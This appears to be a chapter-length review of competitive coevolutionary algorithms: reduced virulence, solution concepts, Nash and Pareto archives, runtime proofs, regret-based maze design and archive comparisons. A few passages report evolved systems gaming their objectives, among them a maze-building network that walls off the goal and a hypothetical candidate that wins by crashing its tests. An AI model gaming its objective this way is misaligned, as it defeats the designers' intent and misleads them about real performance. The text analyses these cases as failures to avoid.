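Cartlidge later used a different handicap, in which parasites had single strings but their mutations were biased towards 1s. In one run with ordinary scoring, the populations disengaged twice. Cartlidge repeated the run with the same random numbers but switched *v* to 0.75 just before the second disengagement, which then didn't happen. In a run with a stronger bias, the switch came after the populations had disengaged, and it had no effect.

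The formula can't help at that point because every parasite has an *x* of 1 and earns the same score of 0.89. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting populations apart and timing how long they took to meet. Over 30 runs per setting, *v* made no difference. But *v* matters once the populations meet, because if one parasite then loses a game, ordinary scoring makes it the least fit and the populations separate again, whereas a *v* of 0.75 makes it the fittest.

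### What weakening costs

A weaker opponent also puts less pressure on the hosts. Cartlidge measured this by having a single population compete against itself, so no other population could leave it behind. After 600 generations, the average player had 99.1% ones with *v* at 1, 94.8% at 0.75 and 75.1% at 0.5. So when disengagement isn't a risk, weakening opponents only makes the players worse.

The best *v* depends on how large an advantage the parasites have, which a designer rarely knows in advance. The advantage can also switch sides during a run. Lists have the easier task at the start, but near-perfect sorting networks may have the advantage later. And because *x* is relative to the best parasite's score, the formula holds parasites back even when they are losing. If the best parasite wins only two games out of five, a parasite that wins one gets the full reward when *v* is 0.5.

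Reduced virulence also means that selection no longer favors the hardest tests. Suppose every network in the population shares a flaw, and one parasite consists entirely of lists that expose it. That parasite defeats every host, so with *v* below 1 it scores lower than one that defeats only some of them. The program can't use it to identify the best current network, but it would become very informative as soon as one network lost the flaw, and by then it may have died out.

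Theory does not yet provide a general way to choose the setting. In *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, Lehre (2022) calls it an open challenge to predict when coevolution will be efficient and reliable. Lehre proved that one algorithm solves a simple class of problems in a reasonable time under some settings but almost certainly needs exponential time under others. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) still lists disengagement among the main difficulties of competitive coevolution.

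### Sorting networks

The counting game was designed to produce disengagement, so it can't show whether the remedy is useful elsewhere. Cartlidge and Bullock also tested the remedy on Hillis's original problem, sorting networks. In the thesis version, each host was a network of 45 comparisons for sorting 13 numbers, and each parasite was a set of 40 lists. Each host met one parasite per generation, and its score was the number of those 40 lists it sorted.

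This problem has an outside measure of quality. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so 8,192 inputs are enough to grade a 13-number network completely. For each setting, Cartlidge averaged the best network's grade over 30 runs, with populations of 25 to 225.

When the program paired hosts and parasites from across the whole population, a *v* of 0.75 or 0.5 gave significantly better networks than ordinary scoring. The difference was largest in small populations, where disengagement is most likely. With ordinary scoring, coevolved lists of tests did not clearly beat random ones until the population reached 100.

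In another set of runs, hosts and parasites lived on a grid and bred locally, and reduced virulence helped at every population size. Cartlidge attributes this to the same families of lists and networks meeting repeatedly, which led the lists to specialise in the weaknesses of neighbouring networks.

These results support reduced virulence as a practical tool, but the evidence for why it works is less direct. Cartlidge saw long disengaged periods in individual runs with ordinary scoring, but considers the sorting results in the thesis suggestive rather than conclusive, because the problem is complex and hard to analyse.

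### Other ways to keep a contest informative

An older method, Christopher Rosin's phantom parasite, slightly reduces the score of any parasite that beats every opponent, so that it scores no higher than one that loses a single game. In Cartlidge's counting game, this caused less disengagement than ordinary scoring, but it was less effective than setting *v* to 0.75 or 0.5 when the parasites' advantage was large. On sorting networks, it also did worse than reduced virulence.

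Fitness sharing instead makes each opponent worth one point, split among the players who beat it, so a player earns more for beating opponents that few others can beat. This preserves variety but doesn't guarantee engagement, since a very diverse population can still lose every game.

Cartlidge and Bullock compared the two methods in a matching game. Each parasite carried 100 letters, H or T, and tossed a coin weighted by its own mixture. If the coin came up heads, a host won by having an H in at least 30 of the places where the parasite had one, and tails worked the same way for T. A host made entirely of H could therefore do very well on heads but always lost on tails. The designer wanted hosts that could cope with both. The thesis reports these typical outcomes:

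| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1 | Hosts cycled between specialising in heads and in tails | Hosts split into two lasting groups of specialists |
| *v* = 0.5 | Hosts became generalists | Hosts split into two groups, then became generalists |

Sharing stopped the cycling but produced a stable state in which each group won about half its games and no host was good at the whole task. Reduced virulence got rid of the specialists, with or without sharing. Cartlidge and Bullock designed this game to make generalists hard to evolve, so the result shows that the methods differ, but not how often either will succeed.

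A third option is to use more of the information in each contest. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, returned to Sims's cube contests with an algorithm that removed any creature after a set number of defeats. When they counted defeats by the other species, the populations disengaged severely. They then had two members of the same species face a common opponent in turn and recorded a defeat for whichever scored lower. Even if both lost badly, one usually lost by less, so selection could still favor the better one.

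This eliminated disengagement without weakening any player, but it requires scores that measure how badly a player lost. In the counting game, the margin of defeat would show which host had more ones. A chess program that loses every game has no such margin unless the designer invents one, which brings back the problem of writing a fitness function.

### Adjusting virulence during a run

Because the right *v* changes, Cartlidge tried letting the program set it. The thesis measures engagement by how many of the possible scores occur. With five opponents and half points for draws, there are 11 possible scores. If eight of them occur, engagement is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 0.7. One version set *v* to the engagement value, but never below 0.5.

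In the counting game, this avoided most disengagement. It also reached 99.2% ones in the test where a population competed against itself, so it avoided the drawback of a fixed low setting. On sorting networks it did about as well as a fixed *v* of 0.75 or 0.5.

Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, developed a smoother method, AVA, which changes *v* a little in each generation:

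$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta_t \qquad \Delta_t = \mu\,\Delta_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\mu)(\tau - \bar{X}_t)$$

Here *X̄<sub>t</sub>* is the population's average score and *τ* is a target, which they set at 0.56. *v* falls when the population scores above the target and rises when it scores below. The constant *α*, set at 0.0125, controls how fast *v* changes, and *μ*, set at 0.3, carries over part of the previous change. They found AVA more efficient than fixed reduced virulence on sorting networks and on controllers for robots in mazes.

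The designer no longer has to guess *v*, but has to choose three other constants instead. The adjustment is also slow. If parasites win every contest, *v* soon falls by about 0.0055 per generation, so it takes roughly 45 generations to go from 1 to 0.75, whereas the three-string parasites were clearly ahead of their hosts within one or two generations.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed a blunter method that needs no calibration. As the gap between the two sides' average scores widens, their program replaces more of the leading population's best members with copies of its worst, and more of the trailing population's worst members with copies of its best. In the counting game, this kept the populations engaged better than other methods did, but was only about as good at finding the best solutions. Engagement makes progress possible, but discarding the best players can set it back.

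### Tests that are too hard for anyone

Even when a sorting test is too hard for the current networks, there is always some possible network that can sort it. Other problems may have tests that no candidate can pass, and a parasite that finds them will never lose its lead.

One example comes from cellular automata, rows of cells that all update by the same rule, with each cell's update depending only on its neighbours. In a standard task, the row starts with a mixture of ones and zeros, and the rule should turn every cell into whichever was more common. Starting rows get harder as the mixture gets closer to even, and no rule handles all of them correctly. When the mixture is nearly even, changing one cell can reverse the right answer.

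If starting rows evolve to defeat the rules, they therefore head for the half-and-half mixtures, where the results reveal little about which rule is better. Cartlidge cites work by Jan Paredis in 1997 on how hard it is to keep both populations improving in this task. A year later, Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack found that they had to restrain the tests even though they were already using fitness sharing. A later version of their method by Ludo Pagie and colleagues gives a starting row no reward if the rule classifies it correctly. If the rule fails, the reward is

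$$\left|\,\text{share of ones} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

A row with 40% ones that defeats a rule earns 0.1, while a row with 49% earns 0.01, so the most rewarding test is the easiest one that the rule still gets wrong. This scoring worked, but it required knowing in advance what makes a row difficult. Reduced virulence uses only the results of the contests, so it doesn't require that knowledge.

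### Mazes with no way out

The same problem appears when one neural network designs training environments for another. If the designer is rewarded only for the learner's failure, it can wall off the goal of a maze. This is a clearer case of specification gaming than a very hard list, because the maze was meant to train the learner and the designer gets a perfect score for one that can't teach it anything.

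Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues addressed this in their 2020 paper *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the first, the protagonist. The network that builds the mazes receives a reward equal to the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. This difference estimates the protagonist's regret, which is how much worse it did than it could have done.

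The following made-up rewards show the effect.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Reward for a pure adversary | Reward under PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Winding path | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pure adversary that designs mazes does best by walling off the goal. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no more reward for that maze than for an empty room, and it gets the most for a maze that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet. In the 2020 experiments, protagonists trained with PAIRED handled unfamiliar mazes better than those trained by a pure adversary or on random mazes.

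Reduced virulence and PAIRED both withhold the top reward from an unbeatable test, but reduced virulence identifies one by how often it wins, while PAIRED identifies one by whether a second learner, the antagonist, can pass it. Under PAIRED, a maze that defeats the protagonist every time can therefore still earn the full reward. This preserves the incentive to find hard tests, provided that the antagonist is good enough. If both learners fail a solvable maze, it earns no reward, and if they have learned the same things, their results don't differ in ways that could guide the maze builder.

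### What came after PAIRED

Several later methods kept the idea of regret but dropped the network that builds the mazes. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Minqi Jiang and colleagues generated mazes at random, kept those with high estimated regret and trained the learner on them repeatedly. This produced more capable learners than PAIRED did. Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues brought evolution back in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022). Their method, ACCEL, makes small changes to mazes that already have high regret, so difficulty can build up gradually from very simple mazes.

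Ishita Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) that a few changes to PAIRED's training let it match or beat the newer methods. Some of its early weakness therefore came from how the networks learned rather than from the choice of reward.

Choosing mazes by regret also has a flaw, which Michael Beukman and colleagues examined in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors, and the learner can't see which and has time to open only one. It will fail half the time whatever it does, although someone who knew the answer would always succeed. The regret is therefore high, and training can't reduce it. A system that always picks the mazes with the most regret can keep picking ones like this while the learner still has plenty to learn from others. Beukman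 and colleagues' solution is to move on to other mazes once the worst-case regret can't be lowered, without letting the learner get worse on the earlier ones.

These systems can only estimate regret, because they don't know the best possible result in each maze. Alexander Rutherford and colleagues tested the usual estimates in *No Regrets* (2024) and found that these tracked how often the learner succeeded rather than how much it could still learn. As a result, learners spent much of their training on mazes they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues got better results by sampling random mazes and choosing those with the highest value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's success rate on a maze.

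This rule ranks tests in the same order as the reduced-virulence formula does when *v* is 0.5 and the best parasite wins every game, because the reward is then 4*x*(1 − *x*). Both rules favour tests that the learner passes half the time, whether it is halfway to mastering them or just guessing between two options.

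## What is a coevolutionary algorithm searching for, and is it what the designer wanted?

Reduced virulence and regret both change how tests earn rewards, so they also change which candidates rank highest. A candidate that does well on moderately hard tests may not do best on the hardest. To judge whether such a change helps, a designer first has to decide what counts as a solution, a criterion researchers call a solution concept. In *Co-optimization*, Service (2008) explains that a solution concept specifies what form an answer takes and which answers count as solutions. An answer may be one candidate, a set of candidates or a mixture of candidates with probabilities.

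With a fixed fitness function, the criterion for choosing between candidates is usually obvious, because each candidate has one score and the highest is best. In coevolution, a candidate has a separate result against every test, and there are several reasonable ways to combine these results.

### Four answers from one table

Suppose there are three candidates and only three possible tests, and each contest gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1.

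| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Four common solution concepts give four different answers:

| Solution concept | What counts as a solution | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Best average result | The candidate with the highest expected score on a randomly chosen test | A |
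| Best worst case | The candidate whose lowest score is highest | B |
| Nash equilibrium | A mixture of candidates and a mixture of tests, such that neither side gains by changing alone | Half A, half C |
| Pareto set | Every candidate that no other candidate matches on all tests and beats on at least one | A, B and C |

To check the equilibrium, suppose the player tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C. The player's expected score is then 0.5 on every test, so no opponent can push it lower. If the opponent picks test 1 half the time and test 3 the other half, A and C each average 0.5 and B averages 0.4, so the player can't expect more than 0.5. The value of the game is therefore 0.5.

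The coin toss also does better than B on all three tests, although B has the best worst case of any single candidate and belongs to the Pareto set. So it matters whether the answer can be a mixture, as well as how the candidates are ranked. A poker program can use a mixture by choosing its strategy at random before each hand, but an engineer who has to build one bridge needs a single design.

The right concept depends on how the winner will be used. Someone whose robot will meet a random selection of opponents may want the best average performance, while someone defending a computer network against an attacker who picks the weakest point may want the best worst-case performance. The Pareto set suits a designer who wants to see all the trade-offs before choosing. If one candidate does at least as well as every other on every test, it is a solution under all four concepts, so the choice of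 concept hardly matters. A perfect sorting network is such a candidate, but Service notes that many real problems have none.

### When the evolving tests set the weights

The average of 0.67 for A gives each test equal weight. In a coevolutionary run, a test's weight depends on how common it is in the population, and that changes as the tests evolve.

Suppose tests earn rewards for defeating candidates and most candidates are A. Only test 3 defeats A, so test 3 spreads. Once test 3 makes up 80% of the tests and the other two make up 10% each, the average scores are 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C. Selection now favours C, which has the lowest average when the tests have equal weight. When C becomes common, tests 1 and 2 start to win and spread, which gives A the highest average again.

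More generally, if test 3 makes up a share *w* of the tests, the expected scores are

$$A: 1 - w \qquad B: 0.4 \qquad C: w$$

A leads when *w* is below one half, and C leads when it is above. B never leads, because the larger of *w* and 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5. A designer who wants the single candidate with the best worst case will therefore never get it from average scoring in this game, however the tests evolve. The populations can cycle between A and C throughout the run, even though the algorithm correctly favours the candidate with the highest average against the current tests.

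Sevan Ficici developed this diagnosis in a 2004 doctoral thesis. Service summarises it as the suggestion that the failures often seen in coevolution may result from algorithms that implement the desired solution concept incorrectly. On this view, many failed runs correctly searched for a criterion that nobody had chosen.

The diagnosis fits several earlier cases. Selection rewarded high average scores against ten recent opponents, and the predators that backed against a wall and waited achieved them. Mediocre stable states fit for a different reason, which is that the search has found a Nash equilibrium that doesn't require the skill the designer wanted.

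Disengagement fits this explanation less well. When every candidate has the same score, they all satisfy the criterion equally, and the population drifts without searching for anything. Errors from meeting too few opponents also have little to do with the criterion.

Service's experiments are further evidence that the criterion can't explain everything. Service replaced evolution with other search methods, including simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate early in a run to avoid getting stuck. In preliminary tests on number games, simulated annealing and a simple hill-climbing method greatly outperformed the standard coevolutionary algorithm, mainly because the standard algorithm overspecialised. Candidates still earned their scores from contests with evolving rivals, so the difference came from how the algorithms searched.

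### Can the reported solution keep improving?

An obvious response to cycling is to store every behaviour the algorithm discovers. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, considered an idealised algorithm that does this and periodically reports the best solution so far. If the solution concept is Nash equilibrium, those reports are guaranteed to improve monotonically, meaning that they never get worse. The solution concept that the conventional algorithm implements doesn't guarantee this.

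The table shows how average scoring can fail even when the algorithm has a perfect memory. Suppose it knows all three candidates but discovers the tests gradually, and tests 4 and 5 give the same results as test 3.

| Tests known | Average of A | Average of B | Average of C | Best average | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | C | C |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.33 | A | Half A, half C |
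| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C | Half A, half C |

The solution with the best average changed from C to A and back to C, although the algorithm had discarded nothing. Ficici compared solutions with a preference relation that, as Service notes, is asymmetric: if A is preferable to C, then C can't be preferable to A. So at least one of the two changes was not an improvement. Adding tests 4 and 5, which are copies of test 3, changed the averages but not the equilibrium, because an opponent who could already choose test 3 gained nothing from the copies.

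A complete memory also prevents an equilibrium from returning once the algorithm has rejected it. The algorithm rejects an equilibrium when one side can do better by switching to a newly discovered strategy. It then stores that strategy, which continues to rule out the same equilibrium.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. An equilibrium pairs a mixture of candidates with a mixture of tests, so the same candidates can return with different tests. For example, suppose the algorithm has found only candidate B and test 3, so it reports B. It then discovers C, which scores 1 on test 3, and reports C. Finally, it discovers test 1, on which C scores 0, and reports B again. The two equilibria with B differ because the second requires test 1 to make up at least 60% of the test mixture. But the designer receives the same candidate both times, and the worst score across all three tests goes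 from 0.4 with B to 0 with C and back to 0.4.

An algorithm can improve monotonically in Ficici's sense even while the absolute quality of its answer temporarily falls. His definition concerns how the answer changes as the algorithm's knowledge grows, and an algorithm with little knowledge can still replace a good candidate with a bad one.

### Algorithms built for a stated concept

Once researchers had separated these criteria, they could design an algorithm for each. The archives described below use a solution concept to determine what to keep, rather than simply storing old champions.

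Pareto coevolution treats every test as a separate objective and keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates. It also has to keep tests that reveal the differences between candidates. There may be far too many possible tests to run them all, but for each ordered pair in which the first candidate beats the second on some test, storing one such test is enough. With *n* candidates, that takes at most *n*(*n* − 1) tests, or 9,900 for 100 candidates. In the table, tests 1 and 3 reveal all six differences, so test 2 is redundant.

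Edwin de Jong and Pollack called an evaluation "ideal" if it met a standard of this kind, and showed that coevolution can in principle achieve it. They turned the idea into an algorithm that made stable progress on several difficult abstract problems. In practice, the search still has to find the informative tests, and a new candidate may require new ones.

A Pareto set can also be too large to be useful. In rock–paper–scissors it contains all three moves. The tutorial slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* notes that none of them "stands out as being better than the others". This answer is accurate, but it doesn't help a player choose a move.

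MaxSolve, an algorithm from 2005, instead searches for the candidate that passes the most tests, which is the best-average concept when every test is pass or fail. It archives the candidates that pass the most known tests and the tests that at least one of those candidates passes, so impossible tests drop out. On one test problem, MaxSolve was more efficient than an earlier Pareto archive across a range of settings.

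MaxSolve guarantees monotonic progress for best average result, which is consistent with Ficici if progress is measured by counting passes instead of averaging them. In the example with five tests, the largest number of tests that any candidate was known to pass rose from one to two to three, while the reported candidate changed from C to A and back to C. This count can't fall as long as the archive keeps those tests, and it is a lower bound on the number of all possible tests that the best candidate passes.

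For equilibria, Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, proposed a "Nash memory" in 2003. It represents what the search has learned as a mixture of strategies, and it works roughly like this:

1. The search looks for a strategy that beats the current mixture.
2. When it finds one, the program calculates a new equilibrium among that strategy, the ones in the mixture and others in a reserve.
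3. The strategies that the equilibrium uses form the new mixture, and the rest go into the reserve.

In the rock–paper–scissors example, suppose the search starts with rock. It finds paper, which becomes the whole mixture, and rock goes into the reserve. It then finds scissors. The equilibrium of the three is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy beats that, so the cycle ends. If the reserve had been too small to hold rock, the program would have compared scissors only with paper and chosen scissors. Rock would then have beaten scissors, and the cycle would have continued.

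The original Nash memory applied only to symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies, so it couldn't handle candidates playing against tests, as in the table. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to asymmetric games. Memory size remained a concern, since a complicated game may need a very large mixture. *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function* (Manning, 2010) applied a version with limited memory to Othello.

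### How long the search takes

These guarantees don't limit how long a search takes, so a search could improve monotonically and still be too slow to be useful. Since 2022, Per Kristian Lehre and colleagues at the University of Birmingham have been proving how long particular coevolutionary algorithms need. To do this, they must first define exactly what the algorithms are searching for.

*Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Lin, 2025) analyses a game called Diagonal. Candidates and tests are strings of *n* bits, and a candidate passes a test if it has at least as many ones. This is close to the earlier single-number game, except that the candidate wins ties. The goal is to reach the pair in which both strings are all ones. Only the all-ones candidate can pass the all-ones test, which is the hardest.

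Lehre's algorithm, PDCoEA, selects candidates and tests in pairs. It draws two pairs at random, and the first pair wins if it meets both of these conditions:

- The first candidate does at least as well as the second candidate on the first test.
- The first test is at least as hard for the first candidate as the second test is.

If the first pair doesn't meet the conditions, the second pair wins. The program then mutates a copy of the winner. The conditions reflect the solution concept because an equilibrium pair meets them when compared with every other pair.

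Lehre and Lin proved that two simpler algorithms, which keep only one candidate and one test, almost certainly need a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. As in the single-number game, many small changes don't affect who wins, so the simplest of these algorithms wanders at random. For PDCoEA with a large enough population and a low mutation rate, they proved that the number of evaluations is very likely to grow no faster than

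$$\lambda n(\lambda^2 + n^2)$$

apart from a constant factor, where *λ* is the population size. The population has to be larger than some constant times the logarithm of *n*.

The proof also assumes that every string starts with exactly half its bits set to one, and that a constant share of the tests stays near the population's current level. Lehre and Lin leave open what happens without these assumptions. Their experiments suggest that the algorithm is faster than the formula implies. With 1,000-bit strings and the best settings, it needed about 2.7 million evaluations on average. The algorithm worked well when mutation changed 0.3 bits per string on average, but it became inefficient above 0.5.

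Populations can lose the equilibrium after finding it. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) analyzes when they keep it. The paper pairs every candidate in one population with every member of the other and measures the share *γ* of those pairs that are at the equilibrium. An algorithm is stable at a given *γ* if it is overwhelmingly likely to maintain that share for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

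Stability depends on *q*, the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. In a general class of games with bit strings and a single solution, no method of selection can make the algorithm stable if *q* is less than *γ*. For PDCoEA, in games with one strict equilibrium (where each player would lose by changing alone), Benford and Lehre guarantee stability if *q* is greater than

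$$\frac{1}{(3\sqrt{\gamma} - 2\gamma)^2}$$

This threshold is lowest, at about 0.79, when 56% of the pairs are at the equilibrium. At 25% it reaches 1, which no probability can exceed, so the result guarantees nothing at or below that share. When an algorithm first discovers the equilibrium, normally only a tiny share of the pairs are there, and the algorithm could lose it before it spreads. Benford and Lehre describe algorithms with a guarantee from the first discovery as a goal for future work.

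Benford and Lehre tested the theory on three zero-sum games, with populations of 10,000 and 25 runs for each combination of settings. In every case, the boundary between stable and unstable runs fell between the limits the theory predicted. The games had to have a known equilibrium because the researchers put it into the starting populations. A designer with a new game doesn't know the equilibrium, and Benford and Lehre say that how to decide when to stop and which player to take as the result is a major open problem.

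### Is any algorithm best for all contests?

A proof that an algorithm does well on one game doesn't show that it does well in general. In ordinary optimisation, the "no free lunch" theorem states that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) proves a version for games. If a class of games is closed under permutation, any two algorithms take the same time, averaged across the class, to find a Nash equilibrium.

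A class of games is closed under permutation if shuffling the strategy labels in any of its games always produces another game in the class. This is a demanding assumption, and Diagonal alone doesn't meet it. In Diagonal, changing one bit of a good string produces another that is nearly as good, so evolution can improve strings in small steps. Shuffling the strings would usually destroy that relationship. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the proof that PDCoEA solves Diagonal efficiently while simpler algorithms fail.

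The theorem also doesn't cover every solution concept. Service reports earlier work showing that free lunches do exist in coevolution, meaning that some algorithms perform better than others on average across all problems. One reason is that a coevolutionary algorithm can choose which contests to run. Suppose the goal is to find the candidate in the table with the highest worst-case score. The algorithm might first run B on all three tests and find that its lowest score is 0.4. It can then reject A as soon as A scores 0 on test 3, and reject C after test 1. That takes five contests instead of nine. A less lucky order would save fewer contests, but stopping early never adds any.

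*Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2009) gives an explicit algorithm for finding the Pareto set that performs better on average than all traditional multi-objective algorithms applied to Pareto coevolution. Whether one method can be best on average therefore depends on the kind of solution the designer wants.

### The right criterion applied to the wrong contest

All of this theory takes the results in the table as given. The rule that produces them, which Service calls the interaction function, takes one individual from each population and returns an outcome. A solution concept combines those outcomes but provides no way to check whether they measure what the designer cares about.

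Suppose a fourth candidate, D, makes any test program run out of memory, as the strange move in five-in-a-row did, and the rules count a crash as a win.

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D, the cheat, has the best average and the best worst case. It is the only candidate in the Pareto set, because it matches or beats the others everywhere, and the only one that an equilibrium needs. All four concepts therefore select D, although they led to different choices among A, B and C. An archive built to preserve the best solution will preserve D, so a good memory makes the problem worse, and fast convergence would only mean finding D sooner.

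The formal theory allows for this too. Benford and Lehre define a problem by its strategies, its payoffs and a set of solutions, and point out that this general definition doesn't ensure that the solutions are meaningful or practical. They get meaningful results by considering only certain classes of problem, such as games with strict equilibria. But that restriction concerns how the payoffs relate to one another, and a faulty rule could still produce them.

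A designer can also choose the wrong tests even when every result is correct. Suppose the designer wants the chess program with the best average result against all possible chess programs, weighted equally. Most of those opponents will play nonsense, so the winner may be excellent at punishing nonsense and mediocre against anyone who has learned the game. The designer could correct this by weighting the opponents differently, without changing how a game is scored.

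When the algorithm produces an unwelcome winner, the designer should therefore check individual contests before changing the algorithm. If D's wins are really crashes, the designer needs to repair the contest or its scoring rule. If C really passes test 3 and fails the other two, its scores are accurate, and the mistake was selecting for the best average against whichever tests happened to be common.

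## Do archives of past opponents produce lasting progress?

When selection depends on whichever tests happen to be common, a designer can try to stop old tests from disappearing, usually by storing past opponents in an archive and making new candidates face some of them. Archives help, but in a large comparison published in 2025, the best robots came from an algorithm that keeps no archive and instead checks each change against opponents it has held back.

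### Three devices from 1997

Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, tested three remedies on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

The hall of fame counters forgetting by storing the best individual of every generation. New candidates play a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents. A strategy that works only against the latest opponents loses to older ones, so it is harder for a population to keep returning to earlier strategies. In the programming game Core War, *Digital Red Queen* (2026) reports fewer cycles when programs face more of their predecessors. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, compares the hall of fame to elitism, which copies the best candidates unchanged into the next generation, except that the hall of fame is meant to improve testing.

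Competitive fitness sharing, which splits one point per opponent among the players who beat it, protects rare abilities. Player *i* scores

$$f_i = \sum_{j \in X_i} \frac{1}{N_j}$$

where *X<sub>i</sub>* is the set of opponents that *i* defeated and *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of players that defeated opponent *j*. Suppose nine players out of ten beat the same two easy opponents, and the tenth beats only a hard opponent that defeats everyone else. The nine earn 0.22 each and the tenth earns 1. If the program simply counted wins, the tenth player would come last, and the population would probably lose its only answer to the hard opponent.

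Shared sampling reduces the number of contests while keeping the sample of opponents varied enough not to encourage overspecialisation. The program first picks the opponent that won most often in the previous generation. It then picks one that did well where the first did badly, and continues until the sample is large enough.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, used all three devices on a small Go board and then switched them off one at a time. With all three, the networks needed 7 generations on average to beat a program called Gnugo. They needed 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. The hall of fame made the least difference, but Gnugo played poorly on small boards, so the networks may have beaten it before forgetting did much damage.

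### How a growing archive slows adaptation

A hall of fame can also hold a population back. Robots that Nolfi and Floreano trained against one tended to lose to robots that had faced only recent opponents. Miconi and Channon attribute this to "ossification", in which more and more of the selection pressure becomes fixed as the archive grows, and the robots adapt to the history of one particular run.

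If a program draws ten opponents at random from all past champions, the newest champion has a 10% chance of being among them at generation 100, but only a 0.1% chance at generation 10,000. By then, a new trick by the other side has almost no effect on selection. Playing every stored champion doesn't solve this, because the newest is still only one opponent in 10,000. Testing one candidate per generation this way for 10,000 generations would also take about 50 million contests, compared with 100,000 if each candidate met ten opponents.

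### Four algorithms in the same chase

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), by Stefano Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca, compares four algorithms on simulated predator and prey robots. The robots were 17 cm wide, had 360-degree cameras, and moved in an arena 3 metres square. The prey could drive slightly faster than the predators. A chase lasted up to 1,000 steps, or 100 simulated seconds. Predators scored more the sooner they touched the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

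Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each algorithm ten times, with 75 billion steps per run, or nearly 240 years of simulated time. They gave every algorithm the same number of steps, rather than generations, because some algorithms do much more testing per generation.

In all four, the program made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent, tested each against ten opponents, and used the scores to estimate how to adjust the parent. The main differences lay in how the program chose opponents and which changes it kept:

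- Archive is essentially Rosin and Belew's hall of fame. Each species has one parent, and the ten opponents come at random from all past champions.
- Maxsolve* adapts MaxSolve, which looks for the candidate that passes the most tests. It limits the archive to 25,000 robots. When the archive is full, the program deletes a robot whose average results never exceed those of another stored robot against opponents from any of ten periods of the run.
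- Archive* evolves ten separate populations per species that contribute to one shared archive, which makes the stored opponents more varied.
- Generalist has no archive. It keeps 80 parents per species and uses most of the opposing population to check whether an improvement is general.

The Generalist algorithm works as follows for predators, and in the same way for prey:

1. It tests all 80 predators against all 80 prey.
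2. It copies ten predators at random and picks the ten prey that do best against them.
3. It evolves the copies for 20 generations against those ten prey only.
4. It tests the evolved copies against all 80 prey, including the 70 it held back.
5. A copy replaces one of the worst predators only if it does better than that predator in this wider test.

For example, suppose the worst predator averages 0.38 against all 80 prey. One evolved copy scores 0.7 against the ten prey it trained on but 0.3 against the other 70, so it averages 0.35 and the program discards it. Another copy scores 0.5 against the ten and 0.42 against the rest, so it averages 0.43 and the program keeps it. If the program had compared scores against the ten training prey alone, it would have chosen the first copy.

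Machine-learning researchers use held-back data in much the same way, to detect when a model has learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

### What the four algorithms achieved

Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from each of the last 40 generations of each run, and matched all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The table gives the average scores.

| | Archive | Maxsolve* | Archive* | Generalist |
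|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Prey | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

If an escape counts as 100 seconds, the average chase lasted about 43 seconds with a Generalist predator and 72 with an Archive predator. Since 39 of each champion's 40 opponents came from other runs, the scores are reasonable evidence of global progress. Two Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other algorithms.

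Results varied widely across pairings, but Generalist's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant for both species. Archive* also clearly beat Archive. Nolfi and Pagliuca conclude that Archive* beat Maxsolve* too, but neither of their direct comparisons met their own threshold for significance.

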